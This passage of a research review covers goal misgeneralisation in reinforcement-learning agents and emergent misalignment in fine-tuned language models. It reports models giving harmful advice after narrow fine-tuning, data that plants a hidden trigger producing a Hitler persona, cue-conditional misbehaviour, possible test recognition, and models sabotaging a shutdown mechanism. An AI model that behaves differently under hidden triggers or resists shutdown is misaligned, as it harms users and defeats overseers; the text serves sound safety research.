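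Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. The first is that the agent is heading for some goal, and p_agt(τ) is the path's probability averaged over possible goals. The second is that the agent is a "device" with a fixed reaction to each observation, and p_dev(τ) is the path's probability averaged over possible devices. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

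On a small grid, this method gave paths to the goal's old location a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed. Paths that were mostly random got 0.07. The experimenters wrote programs to produce these paths, so the test shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but not that it would work on trained agents. The method also needs a list of possible goals, and the computation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

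Even when an agent is clearly heading somewhere, its path may fit several goals. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the end wall" predict the same behaviour as long as the agent can't pass through the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which supports "go right".

The agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward and guides training, pointed to a different goal. Its estimate was highest just before the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. A tester who inferred the goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

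Sometimes the training reward doesn't establish which goal is right. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. That is a failure only if the designers meant it to follow shape rather than colour.

### "Write insecure code" or "behave badly"

Fine-tuning a language model on bad examples creates a similar ambiguity. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly". Questions unrelated to code can show which one the model learned, because a model that had learned only the narrow rule would answer them as it did before fine-tuning.

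The fine-tuned model gave some harmful answers to such questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and told users to electrocute themselves. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. They found no such effect after training on secure answers to the same requests, or on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Since the code was the same in the second control, that result suggests that the broad change depends on the motive the examples imply.

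In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the effect by training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so this result suggests that training can easily produce the broad behaviour.

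How often it appears varies enormously. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test items from the training domain. They report the shift

(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. A rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, the shifts ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Control models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost none.

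Neither extreme is easy to interpret. Ministral lost about 7 points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may just be errors. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched, which may be why its behaviour hardly changed. Each combination also used only one seed.

Results also depend on the choice of questions. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions most studies use, but it raised discriminatory behaviour by 0.18 on the shift scale. The misalignment rate also varies with scoring, ranging from 3.7% to 12.9% when Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) rescored identical answers with different judge models and cut-offs.

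Most of these models still answer most ordinary questions acceptably, so "behave badly" describes a change in the probabilities of their answers rather than a rule they follow on every input. The description is useful because the change extends well beyond the training topic.

### Why training favours the broad change

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters that the model learned to represent from its original training text. They split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after bad fine-tuning. One of these features corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

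This is good evidence that the feature helps control the behaviour, but it does not fully explain why training strengthens a general feature instead of making a change specific to code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from Soligo and colleagues that the general solution is easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability. That would make this a case of inductive bias. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also varied the learning-rate schedule while training one model on risky financial advice. No run had clearly better general behaviour at an equal or lower training loss. But the search was small, and they note that all the runs may have ended up at the same solution.

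*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival account, attributing the effect in its subtitle to narrow fine-tuning eroding earlier safety training. Erosion can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because the competing accounts rest on different models and data.

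Training can cause misalignment even when the examples are harmless. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by training on examples of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Gupta and colleagues repeated this with a small Llama model and found bad behaviour in 5.88% of coherent answers. A rate of a few per cent after training on harmful data could therefore arise as much because the examples are strange as because they are harmful.

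In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that each matched a detail of Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Those 90 answers came with an unusual formatting instruction. When a prompt contained that instruction, the trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers.

### Changing which rule the model learns

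Tan and colleagues tried to keep the narrow behaviour and prevent the broad one by adding an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, then removing it for testing. This inoculation prompt greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes, while the models kept the narrow behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. In support of this, a similarly worded prompt that did not mention the flaw in the code had no such effect.

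*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, reports that prompts work better the more strongly they elicit the bad behaviour before training. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which proposes an alternative method, found that its prompts often failed to elicit the behaviour, perhaps because the models refused.

Developers can also mix good examples in with the bad ones or train on good ones afterwards. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly quick recoveries, but attributes them largely to differences in the length of the training answers.

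These measures can also leave a third rule in place: behave badly when the prompt resembles the bad examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested for it by adding cues from the training data to ordinary questions:

| Model and training | Bad answers without cue | Bad answers with cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions mentioning fishing, seafood or the sea |
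| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% when told to answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | near 0% | 0.4% when told to answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% with similar teaching language |

The ordinary chats contain no such cues, so they contradict "behave badly everywhere" but not the conditional rule. Later training on good examples nearly eliminated the problem in this case, and the teaching data had almost no effect on GPT-4o, so a model might learn the conditional rule but isn't certain to.

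Inoculation prompts can become cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction, the models from most of the ten training runs almost never gave the name Hitler, but with it the rate was close to 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" produced the name at substantial rates. Results differed greatly between seeds. A second inoculation prompt had far fewer unwanted triggers.

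### Why disagreement tests are harder for goals

A tester can write Equal-count and Nested as short functions and generate strings on which they give different answers. But nobody can list all the goals that fit a language model's training, or all the conditions that might switch the model from one goal to another. A test of general questions would have missed the poisonous recipes, and the experimenters knew to mention fishing only because they had made the data.

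The situation that would reveal the model's goal may also be too rare or dangerous to stage. A tester can't give an agent control of a real power grid to see whether it would misuse it, and a simulation may lack the features that would affect the agent's choice. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Dubiński and colleagues did not study such recognition, but they found that a formatting instruction can be enough to change a model's behaviour.

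### Whether "goal" is the right word

Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers often infer human-like motives from behaviour that has simpler explanations. A model can produce the same output because it is following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a learned heuristic such as "finish the task", or pursuing a real internal goal. For example, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow shutdown. One study interpreted this as self-preservation, but a follow-up traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task. Gupta and colleagues don't reject words such as "deception" or "goal", but they want controls that rule out simpler explanations.

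Saying that the CoinRun agent's goal is to go right means only that it acts as if it were maximising progress to the right, across new levels with new obstacles. This is a claim about inputs and outputs, like the claim that a network follows Nested on all strings. It does not require the network to represent a destination or plan a route, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate internal optimisation. The experiments on emergent misalignment require an even weaker sense of "goal", since they measure only how often bad answers appear outside the training topic.

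Predicting that a model would find new ways to protect its goal from correction requires further testing. The tester would have to block the model's usual method and see whether it found another, while controlling for confusion and role-play.

Another game from Langosco and colleagues shows how the weak sense can mislead. The agent earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. "Collect keys" describes this well, but the agent also sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach keys it already had, which were displayed in its inventory. A learned tendency to move towards anything that looks like a key explains both behaviours, while a goal of owning keys explains only the first.
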